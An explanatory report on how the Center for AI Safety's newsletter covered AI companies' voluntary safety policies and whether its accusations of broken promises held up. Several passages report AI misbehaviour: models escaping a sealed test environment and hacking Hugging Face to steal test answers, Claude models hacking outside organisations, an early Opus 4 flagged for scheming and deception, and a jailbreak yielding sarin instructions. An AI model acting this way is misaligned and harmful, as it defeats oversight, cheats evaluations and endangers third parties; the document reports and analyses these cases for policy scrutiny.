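# How the AI Safety Newsletter has covered AI companies' safety policies and commitments

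## What is the AI Safety Newsletter, and which safety policies does it report on?

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a regular digest of news about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco. CAIS launched it in 2023 and sent out issue 86 on 24 November 2026. An issue has a headline story and one or two others, with "No technical background required", according to CAIS. CAIS also releases narrated issues as a podcast. The newsletter covers the companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and reports on what those companies promise about safety. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which companies make in public without being legally required to make them or having a regulator enforce them.

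On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the Center for AI Safety describes the newsletter as weekly, but it has published 86 issues since 2023, or about two a month. From late July 2026, a new issue appeared every second Tuesday. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists Aidan O'Gara and Dan Hendrycks as the writers of earlier issues. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks signed every issue between June and November 2026, and Alice Blair joined them for two.

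Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which lists "advocating for safety standards" as part of its mission, alongside research and training researchers, and argues for AI regulation. CAIS therefore has a stake in whether voluntary commitments work, a question its newsletter covers, because the case for new laws is weaker if they do. This does not make the reporting wrong, and an advocacy group has good reason to read company documents closely, but readers have reason to check any claim that a company broke its word against the company's text in force at the time.

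### How a frontier safety policy works

Two of the promises, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, are joint pledges by many companies. The other three are frontier safety policies, in which a single company sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Such policies are now common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares those of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

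In these policies, companies start with a harm and work out what ability a model would need to cause it. They are selective about which harms they include. OpenAI, for instance, tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and only where existing tools could not already do the same. Companies then set a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious enough to call for new safeguards.

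The next step is testing, which is difficult because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the relevant knowledge, and a determined attacker may be able to extract it. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google adds a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches the actual threshold.

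If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others stop users from getting dangerous help. In the simplest version of the idea, a company that cannot provide adequate safeguards must withhold the model or stop developing it. The policies differ most on this last step.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) (RSP), for example, sets a threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic's staff had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the model needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even without proof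 that it had crossed the threshold. Each ASL ties a level of dangerous capability to required safeguards.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes four layers of safeguards against misuse that the company planned in 2024 for ASL-3. Access controls allow looser settings for vetted users, such as safety testers. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read prompts and answers in real time and can block them. Slower monitoring then examines the answers in more detail, and a rapid-response procedure finds and patches "jailbreaks", the tricks that get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic emphasises jailbreaks because it worries about large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and it thinks a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. It also planned security measures, including a rule that several people must authorise access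 to the weights, and fake weights as bait for intruders.

Under its first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The company gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, a change that the newsletter criticised. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but says it cannot guarantee that they will succeed against attackers who keep adapting.

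### The two joint pledges

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The pledge has no capability thresholds and doesn't require a company to hold back a model that does badly in a test.

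Ten months later, in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul. Frontier safety policies were spreading beyond the first few companies at the time, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own that month. When it revised that policy the following February, Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards and said that companies still had to work out the right thresholds and safeguards.

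### The three company policies

All three companies describe their policies as unfinished and have revised them, so any claim about what a company promised needs the date of the version it refers to. Most of the history below comes from the changelog in Anthropic's policy and the version list on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page.

| Policy | First version | Revisions | Current version in late 2026 |
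|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 3.0 (February 2026), and several smaller ones | 3.4, of 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Rewrite announced in August 2026 | 2, of 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1, of 17 April 2026 |

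These policies are voluntary, but GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies have responded by keeping separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's current RSP has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for systems that could automate AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also keeps a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

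Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all the competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crosses only a biological weapons threshold triggers neither. In any other case, the company would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances, and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its own judgement of what its rivals are doing.

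OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level must have safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer.

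A real case tested the halt clause in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and by 15 September the newsletter was reporting Astra's release.

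So OpenAI slowed down, which was a real sacrifice, but it did not halt Astra's development altogether. It could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is all the clause requires. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August. The September rating was still based on the old text.

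**Google DeepMind's** first Frontier Safety Framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and recommends a degree of security for each. In version 3.1 it added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Rijo (2026) described the same features in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

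Google may release a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable, with the help of a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough). The same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company where the danger is AI research or misalignment. Further development does not require this approval, and Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to halt. Google does attach security conditions to further development, but it may decide that its existing security is adequate.

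### Broken, rewritten or vague

People who accuse a company of abandoning a safety promise can mean different things. The simplest is that the company didn't do something specific that the policy in force required. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. This was a minor delay, but it clearly broke the policy because the policy set a specific deadline. Anthropic also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal.

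A company can also rewrite a promise before it binds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 revision, according to Fortune, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's wording is narrower. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards under the conditions described above, but does not simply waive them. Either way, a rewrite avoids a breach because the company complies with the policy in force when it releases the model. The fair questions are whether the company announced the change, what reasons it gave, and how close it was to the point where the old rule would have constrained it.

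Other promises are so vague that an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken them. Google will release a model if it judges the remaining risk "acceptable", and it may consider how effective its safeguards are, how widely it will deploy the model, and whether other companies already offer something similar with weaker protections. It concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

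Companies sometimes have good reasons for vague wording. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months because the three-month rule had pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and it later dropped fixed lists of future safeguards as "overly rigid". The science of testing models is young, and a precise rule can turn out to be the wrong one. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument at each threshold that the risk is contained, but it admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

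## What did the newsletter say new pledges promised and left out?

### The White House commitments

The White House announced the seven companies' commitments on Friday 21 July 2023, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led with them in its *AI Safety Newsletter #16* the following week. CAIS called them "timely and technically well-informed" and supported them as a precedent for cooperation on safety and for binding law. It also noted that they covered only future models more powerful than those then available, so they excluded the chatbots people were already using.

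CAIS wrote that the companies had promised to "red team" their models, which means searching for ways a model could cause harm, with particular attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They had also promised to publish reports on their systems' capabilities and risks. They had not agreed to disclose their training data, which CAIS thought probably contained a great deal of copyrighted work.

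CAIS saw two benefits in the promise to improve security. It would keep powerful models away from criminals, and a company that did not fear losing its secrets would feel less pressure to race and have more time for safety work. But the commitments did not stop a company from publishing a model's weights, and a promise to guard weights does little once they are public. Meta had just released LLaMA 2 for nearly anyone to use, along with a report on its safety features, and a week later someone posted an "uncensored" version.

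CAIS was more hopeful about marking AI-generated content than some researchers, who suspected that reliable watermarks were impossible because developers train models to closely imitate real text and images. It pointed out that companies already keep records of most of their models' output, and that a member of the public could submit a text or picture to be checked against those records. This would not work for a model like LLaMA 2, because people can run it on their own computers and Meta has no record of the results.

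The most important gap the newsletter identified was that the companies had promised to assess risks but not to respond to them in any particular way, and had drawn no "red line" of dangerous ability beyond which they would withhold a model. CAIS was right, because a company could have tested a model, found that it helped people make biological weapons, published a report about it and released the model anyway without breaking a specific term. That would have defeated the purpose of the pledge, which the White House presented as a way to make products safe before release.

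AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) identified another gap that day, noting that some commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account. CAIS did not raise this gap in issue 16, but the plan it described there would have addressed it. Under the plan, taken from a new research paper, experts outside the companies would write the safety standards, as they do in aviation and nuclear engineering. Governments would protect whistleblowers and require companies to register their most powerful models. They would then enforce the standards, at first through voluntary commitments and later by law. CAIS also suggested that companies could accept legal liability for harm their systems caused.

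CAIS therefore saw the pledge as a first step, and OpenAI described it similarly. CAIS quoted OpenAI's announcement, which said the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues".

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Two months later, Anthropic published a policy that did set out how it would respond to danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #23*, from October 2023, covered the policy in three paragraphs of a story that also reported Amazon's $1.25 billion investment in the company and a new trust to which most of Anthropic's board would answer. CAIS explained that Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities and assign it a risk level. Anthropic had promised to improve its security and reduce the risks before it trained or released a model at a higher level, but CAIS pointed out that the company "has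 not committed to avoid developing or releasing models with dangerous capabilities".

This was a fair account of what Anthropic had left out. The RSP set conditions for building dangerous models but did not promise never to build them. The word "before" also made clear that the safeguards had to come first.

But CAIS did not mention Anthropic's promise to pause if the safeguards were late, which GovAI's later analysis describes. That promise most clearly set the RSP apart from the White House commitments, which CAIS had criticised that summer for requiring no particular response. Leaving it out made the policy sound weaker than it was. The omission mattered more once Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, because someone who had read only issue 23 would not have known that it existed.

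CAIS thought the RSP could make Anthropic less likely to release a catastrophic model by accident, but it was more worried about people who would build one on purpose. It argued that if models became good at cyberattacks and at manipulating people, countries might deliberately build and deploy them, "undercutting the value of corporate commitments". The US Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and the CIA had all announced AI initiatives in the preceding weeks.

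The argument is sound, but it applies to more than voluntary commitments. A law that binds only companies has the same weakness, which legislators could fix only by extending the law to the government's own projects. A company's policy may still have some effect if a military has to buy models from that company, because the company can refuse to sell them or set conditions.

### Six companies' policies and the G7 code

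At the end of October 2023, the British government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit and had asked leading companies to describe how they assessed and reduced risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported that six had done so and that Britain had published a review of their policies. It described only one difference between the companies, which was whether to release models openly. Meta argued that publishing its models would improve safety, while OpenAI, DeepMind and others preferred to keep control of theirs to watch for misuse.

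In July, CAIS had complained that the White House commitments lacked a set response to danger and a red line. It did not say whether the six policies included either. It wrote that the policies had "important differences", but did not say which companies, if any, had specified when they would hold a model back.

The same story covered the G7's voluntary code of conduct, under which companies would evaluate catastrophic risks from their systems, invest in cybersecurity, and detect and prevent misuse of models in use. CAIS gave all these measures a stricter verdict than it had given in July. It called them "no substitute for binding legal requirements" and added that a promise to assess and reduce a risk does not guarantee that the risk will fall to a manageable level.

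The lead story in issue 25 gave some support to CAIS's hope that pledges would set a precedent for binding rules. It covered President Biden's new executive order on AI, which required companies planning to train a model with significantly more computing power than GPT-4 to notify the government beforehand, report on their security and share their test results. CAIS welcomed the information this would give the White House, but noted that the order did not require companies to adopt effective safety practices. The order therefore made the promised testing and information sharing mandatory, but let companies decide how to respond to a bad result. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

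The issue mistakenly dates the White House commitments to June 2023. They were made in July, and CAIS reported them that month.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's framework began with a new Preparedness team, which the company announced in October 2023. In issue 25, the Center for AI Safety gave this news one line in a closing list of 17 links. It had given Anthropic's RSP three paragraphs a few weeks earlier, but Anthropic had published a full policy, while OpenAI had only announced a team and a public challenge to identify ways of misusing AI.

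OpenAI (2023) then published the framework on 18 December as a "beta" version that limited the development or deployment of models according to their level of risk. The newsletter's next issue, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), came out on 23 December, according to the listing on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forum posts. The issue does not mention the framework, but this is weak evidence of neglect because it was a special edition about CAIS's own work that year and carried no regular news.

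Issue 28 is more useful for what it discloses about CAIS's ties to the industry. CAIS researchers were helping several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to red-team their models, and CAIS was advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Working with some of the companies whose promises it judged could have given CAIS a better understanding of how they test their models, but it is also a reason for readers to check CAIS's praise as carefully as its criticism.

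Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI revised its own in April. That spring, the newsletter's coverage of OpenAI was mainly about who would control the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* led with an open letter in which former employees and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. In May, *AI Safety Newsletter #54* led with OpenAI's revised plan, which dropped a proposal for the nonprofit that oversees the company to sell its controlling shares. The second stories in these issues were about a competition for safety benchmarks and an international meeting in Singapore on research priorities.

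CAIS had a reasonable case for these priorities. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough under the Preparedness Framework, so whoever controls the company controls how it applies the framework. Still, the revision changed what OpenAI had promised to do about dangerous models, and neither newsletter issue made it a headline story.

Judging by more recent headlines, Google seems to get less of the newsletter's attention than OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Center for AI Safety's archive, OpenAI appears in the titles or subtitles of five of the 12 issues from June to November 2026, Anthropic in four and Google in none. But headlines are a crude measure, and Google's latest revision came in April, before these issues.

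The newsletter summarized Anthropic's policy within weeks of its launch but gave the first news of OpenAI's preparedness work only a single link. None of this shows that it neglected the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks overall. A launch story would most likely have appeared in issue 29, the first regular issue after OpenAI's framework came out, or in issues 35 and 36, from around the time of Google DeepMind's launch in May 2024. Judging whether the coverage was thin would require counting those issues and the shorter items from the spring of 2025.

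### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, three years after a different president obtained the first White House commitments. Two weeks later, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) made it the lead story, introducing it as a set of "voluntary commitments to AI safety practices" and explaining that "super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI. The term usually refers to systems far more capable than people, so readers could easily have misunderstood the accord's title. Hiscott and Hendrycks do not evaluate the accord in their introduction.

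Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both the 2023 commitments and the accord. Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, were new signatories, while Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection did not sign the accord. The accord has four points, and in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball wrote that it focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The 2023 commitments were vague about outside review, which became one of the main promises in the accord.

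The government's attitude to regulation had changed too. In 2023, the White House was already drafting an executive order when it announced the commitments. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord left room for future regulation, but Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Duball concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. The Center for AI Safety said it supported the first pledge because it was a step towards binding law, and this change in attitude makes it harder to see the accord the same way.

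Wheeler (2026), at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies decide how far their own oversight extends. News reports had raised a similar problem in 2023. Under the accord, a company being audited can make the audit less demanding by shaping the questions the auditor has to answer.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December 2026, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

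| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set out publicly how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

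These dates came after issue 86, the newsletter's most recent. They make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because by January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. The last item is weaker than the others because a company need only "aim" to hold the meeting.

The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits, while each AI company will write its own minimum standards. The five items also don't specify what a company should do if its auditor concludes that a model is dangerous. CAIS found the same gap in the White House commitments in July 2023.

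## Which companies did the newsletter say had gone back on their word, and was it right?

In its newsletter, CAIS accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of failing to keep a promise to the British government. In 2025 and again in 2026, it also accused Anthropic of weakening its own safety policy. The first accusation went further than the evidence. The two against Anthropic alone were mostly accurate, but they were about promises that Anthropic rewrote, and CAIS did not show that the company had broken a rule while it was in force.

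### Testing by the British government

In May 2024, citing a report in Politico, CAIS wrote in *AISN #34* that leading AI companies had committed the previous November to let the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) test their models before deployment, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share theirs. Only Google DeepMind had given access. CAIS's main example was Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then available to the public. Anthropic had released it without giving UK AISI any time to test it.

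CAIS also reported the companies' responses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay a release.

Readers then asked where the companies had made this promise. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one reader suspected that Politico had garbled the story and had seen no good source for the commitment. The issue's author replied with the available evidence. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had told the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. A news article reported that the companies had agreed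 to "deepen" the access they already gave to UK AISI's forerunner. The government's press release was weaker, stating only that governments and companies "recognised that both parties have a crucial role" in testing, before and after deployment.

None of this wording obliges a company to hand over a particular model by a particular time. The issue's author, replying for the Center for AI Safety, accepted this, writing that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to say they had violated specific written commitments. A reader suggested that the "agreement" was only a summit session on safety testing, at which nobody promised anything specific. The author found it odd that no company had said so when Politico asked, but conceded that the reader could be right, and that the companies would then have violated nothing.

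The author also rewrote the opening of the story on the EA Forum. The original opening stated as fact that the companies had committed to share their models, and said Politico's reporting "shows" that these commitments had fallen through. In the new version, Sunak announced the commitment, and the reporting only "suggests" that it fell through. The copy on LessWrong, another forum, has the original opening and no correction.

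The correction also left the story's conclusion unchanged. In both versions, CAIS calls the episode "a strong signal" that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. That conclusion depends on the companies having made a commitment, and the author had just conceded that its terms might never have been clear. The promise was too vague for anyone to show a breach, so the evidence supports only a smaller claim, though one still worth making, that three companies released models without a test that the prime minister had publicly said they supported.

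A similar case arose in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on the same day that Anthropic had left UK AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, out of its pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. Both described this as a first for Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with issue 34, in which CAIS said that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without any such test, unless the two reports were counting from when the tests became routine.

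To show that Anthropic broke a promise rather than ended a practice, a critic would need a text in which the company promised the British institute access. Forum readers were asking for such a text in 2024. The White House commitments of 2023 do not settle the question, because they call for some testing by outside experts but do not name the institute.

The newsletter's next issue, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), came out six days after these reports. Its introduction covers three subjects: the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could cause human extinction; calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies; and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.1 appears in neither the title nor the introduction. The newsletter puts a lot of news in short items further down, so CAIS may have covered the case there, but it gave the case less prominence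 than the dispute over British testing, which opened issue 34.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with its ASL-3 safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) reported that before the release the company had "rolled back several safety and security commitments", and gave two examples.

In its first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to define "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4, the next tier up, before its models reached ASL-3. This was meant to prevent a fast-improving model from reaching ASL-4 before the company had decided how to test for it. Anthropic had not defined the evaluations when it released Opus 4. CAIS explained that the company had removed the requirement in its October 2024 revision of the policy.

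CAIS was therefore right that Anthropic had dropped the promise, and it was careful to say how. Anthropic made the change in a published revision seven months before the release. It said that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a higher set of safeguards. This is a reasonable way to run a policy, but it commits the company to less, because a promise to reconsider a list is much easier to keep than a promise to have finished a set of tests.

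Anthropic also had a technical defence that CAIS did not mention. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made much the same accusation, and a commenter on that post quoted Anthropic's statement that it was applying ASL-3 measures to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". The company had not determined that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. The original promise applied to models that had reached ASL-3, so the commenter wondered whether Anthropic would have broken it at all.

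The reader has a point about the wording of the 2023 policy. CAIS wrote that ASL-3 "designates models that pose substantial risk", which blurs the difference between a model that has crossed the threshold and one that Anthropic could not be sure was below it. The defence is weaker when judged by the purpose of the promise, because a company that cannot tell whether its model has reached one level of danger has good reason to want the tests for the next level ready.

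The other example was that Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, in a revision it dated 14 May 2025. The standard no longer required protection against employees stealing a model's weights if they already had access to "systems that process model weights".

Both examples are rewrites, but this one looks worse because Anthropic changed the standard a week before having to meet it, and so appears to have fitted the rule to the security it had. The new standard excludes some of the people best placed to steal the weights. There is a case for excluding them, since staff who handle the weights in their work are far harder to stop than outsiders, and a standard that no company can meet doesn't protect anyone. But Anthropic could have made that case in 2023 or 2024.

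CAIS did not give Anthropic's reasons for either change. It wrote that voluntary commitments were insufficient "whether or not" the changes were justified, so it did not have to judge whether they were.

The same story listed several reasons to worry about Opus 4 itself. In trials, the model clearly made people better at planning how to acquire biological weapons. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version because of its "scheming and deception". Anthropic said it had fixed the problem, but CAIS saw no sign that Apollo had tested the final version. A researcher had also bypassed the safeguards and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent.

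These findings are serious, but they concern how safe the model was rather than whether Anthropic kept its word. As far as CAIS reported, Anthropic had not promised to follow Apollo's advice or that nobody would ever defeat its safeguards. Readers could easily have taken the findings as further broken promises, because CAIS put them in the same story, directly before the two examples.

### The third version of Anthropic's policy

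In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP, which no longer included the unconditional promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. The following month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the change under the heading "Anthropic Drops Core Safety Commitment" and said Anthropic had removed a "commitment to never release catastrophically harmful AI".

This does not fit well with issue 23, in which CAIS pointed out that Anthropic had not committed to avoid developing or releasing models with dangerous capabilities. A reader of both issues would think Anthropic had abandoned a promise that it never made. The two statements can be reconciled, because a model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm if the safeguards work. But neither mentions the pause that Anthropic had actually promised.

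The heading was still fair, because the pause was the core of the original policy and Anthropic did drop it. Even thezvi, who calls the change "quite the gut punch" in the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make it. So this too was a rewrite, and a much bigger one than the changes of 2024 and 2025, because it removed the consequence that made the thresholds matter.

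Anthropic defended the change openly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CAIS reported this argument accurately in issue 69 and replied that if each company loosens its promises because the others are moving fast, development speeds up further, which gives each company a new reason to loosen them again.

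CAIS's claim about motive was weaker. It wrote that companies were weakening their commitments "as profit incentives grow", and noted that more than a million people a day had recently been signing up to Anthropic's products. The sign-ups show that Anthropic had a lot to lose by pausing, but not that it changed the policy for that reason. The lead story of the same issue is evidence against a profit motive. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It lost its government contract as a result, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from defence contracts. Those limits were terms of use and not part of the RSP, but Anthropic had lost government business by keeping to them, and CAIS did not connect the two stories.

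Issue 69 also leaves out the two narrower promises to delay development and the regular Risk Reports that replaced the old promise. These are weaker than the promise to pause, but readers need to know about them to judge how much Anthropic gave up. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

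In the story's one sentence about Anthropic's two main rivals, OpenAI and Google, CAIS wrote that none of the three companies had "robust commitments against releasing AIs they assess to be highly dangerous". That is true if a "robust" commitment is one a company cannot waive on its own judgement, since all three policies leave room for such waivers. But it leaves out a real difference between the rivals, because OpenAI's framework has a halt clause and Google's does not.

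### Escaped models and a share offering

In the second half of 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was at least as critical of the companies, but it wrote less about what they had promised. *AISN #78*, from August, led with OpenAI models that had broken out of a sealed test environment. OpenAI had removed their guardrails to test their cyber skills. The models got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to one of the test problems. OpenAI didn't notice for several days. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had hacked three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

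CAIS treated the escapes as failures of containment and alignment, and did not mention either company's safety policy. This is the most notable omission in these issues, because readers had good reason to wonder whether the companies had broken their own rules. It is not clear whether they had. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so an escape by a less capable model may not have breached it. Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its nearest threshold, on sabotage, concerns organisations that rely on the AI system, and the three that Claude hacked were outsiders. If the policies permitted what happened, that gap was worth reporting.

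CAIS continued its coverage in *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), which led with new details of how OpenAI's agents had worked together before the attack and reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action.

By November the newsletter was covering Anthropic again, and CAIS was now involved. *AISN #86*, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the company's share offering and the MisAnthropic Statement, a public letter released the day before. More than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The letter charges that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first".

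This is an accusation of hypocrisy rather than of a broken promise. Anthropic has never promised to stay out of that race, and its RSP sets conditions for automating AI research but doesn't rule it out. The signatories also didn't all want the same thing from the company. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, they included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading advocate of faster AI development.

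Hiscott and Hendrycks properly disclose in the story that CAIS led the statement. This is franker than the Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which says only that CAIS "joined" a coalition in signing. The story's headline, however, does not disclose that the accuser is also the publisher.

### Did CAIS judge the companies evenly?

Issue 56 allows a direct comparison, because its other main story was about Google. CAIS praised the company's new video generator and noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model, topped two public rankings, but it did not discuss Google's safety promises. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published the model card, which reports on safety testing, about three weeks later. Critics called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, but the charge is hard to prove because the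 commitments ask for public transparency without setting a deadline for reporting on a new model.

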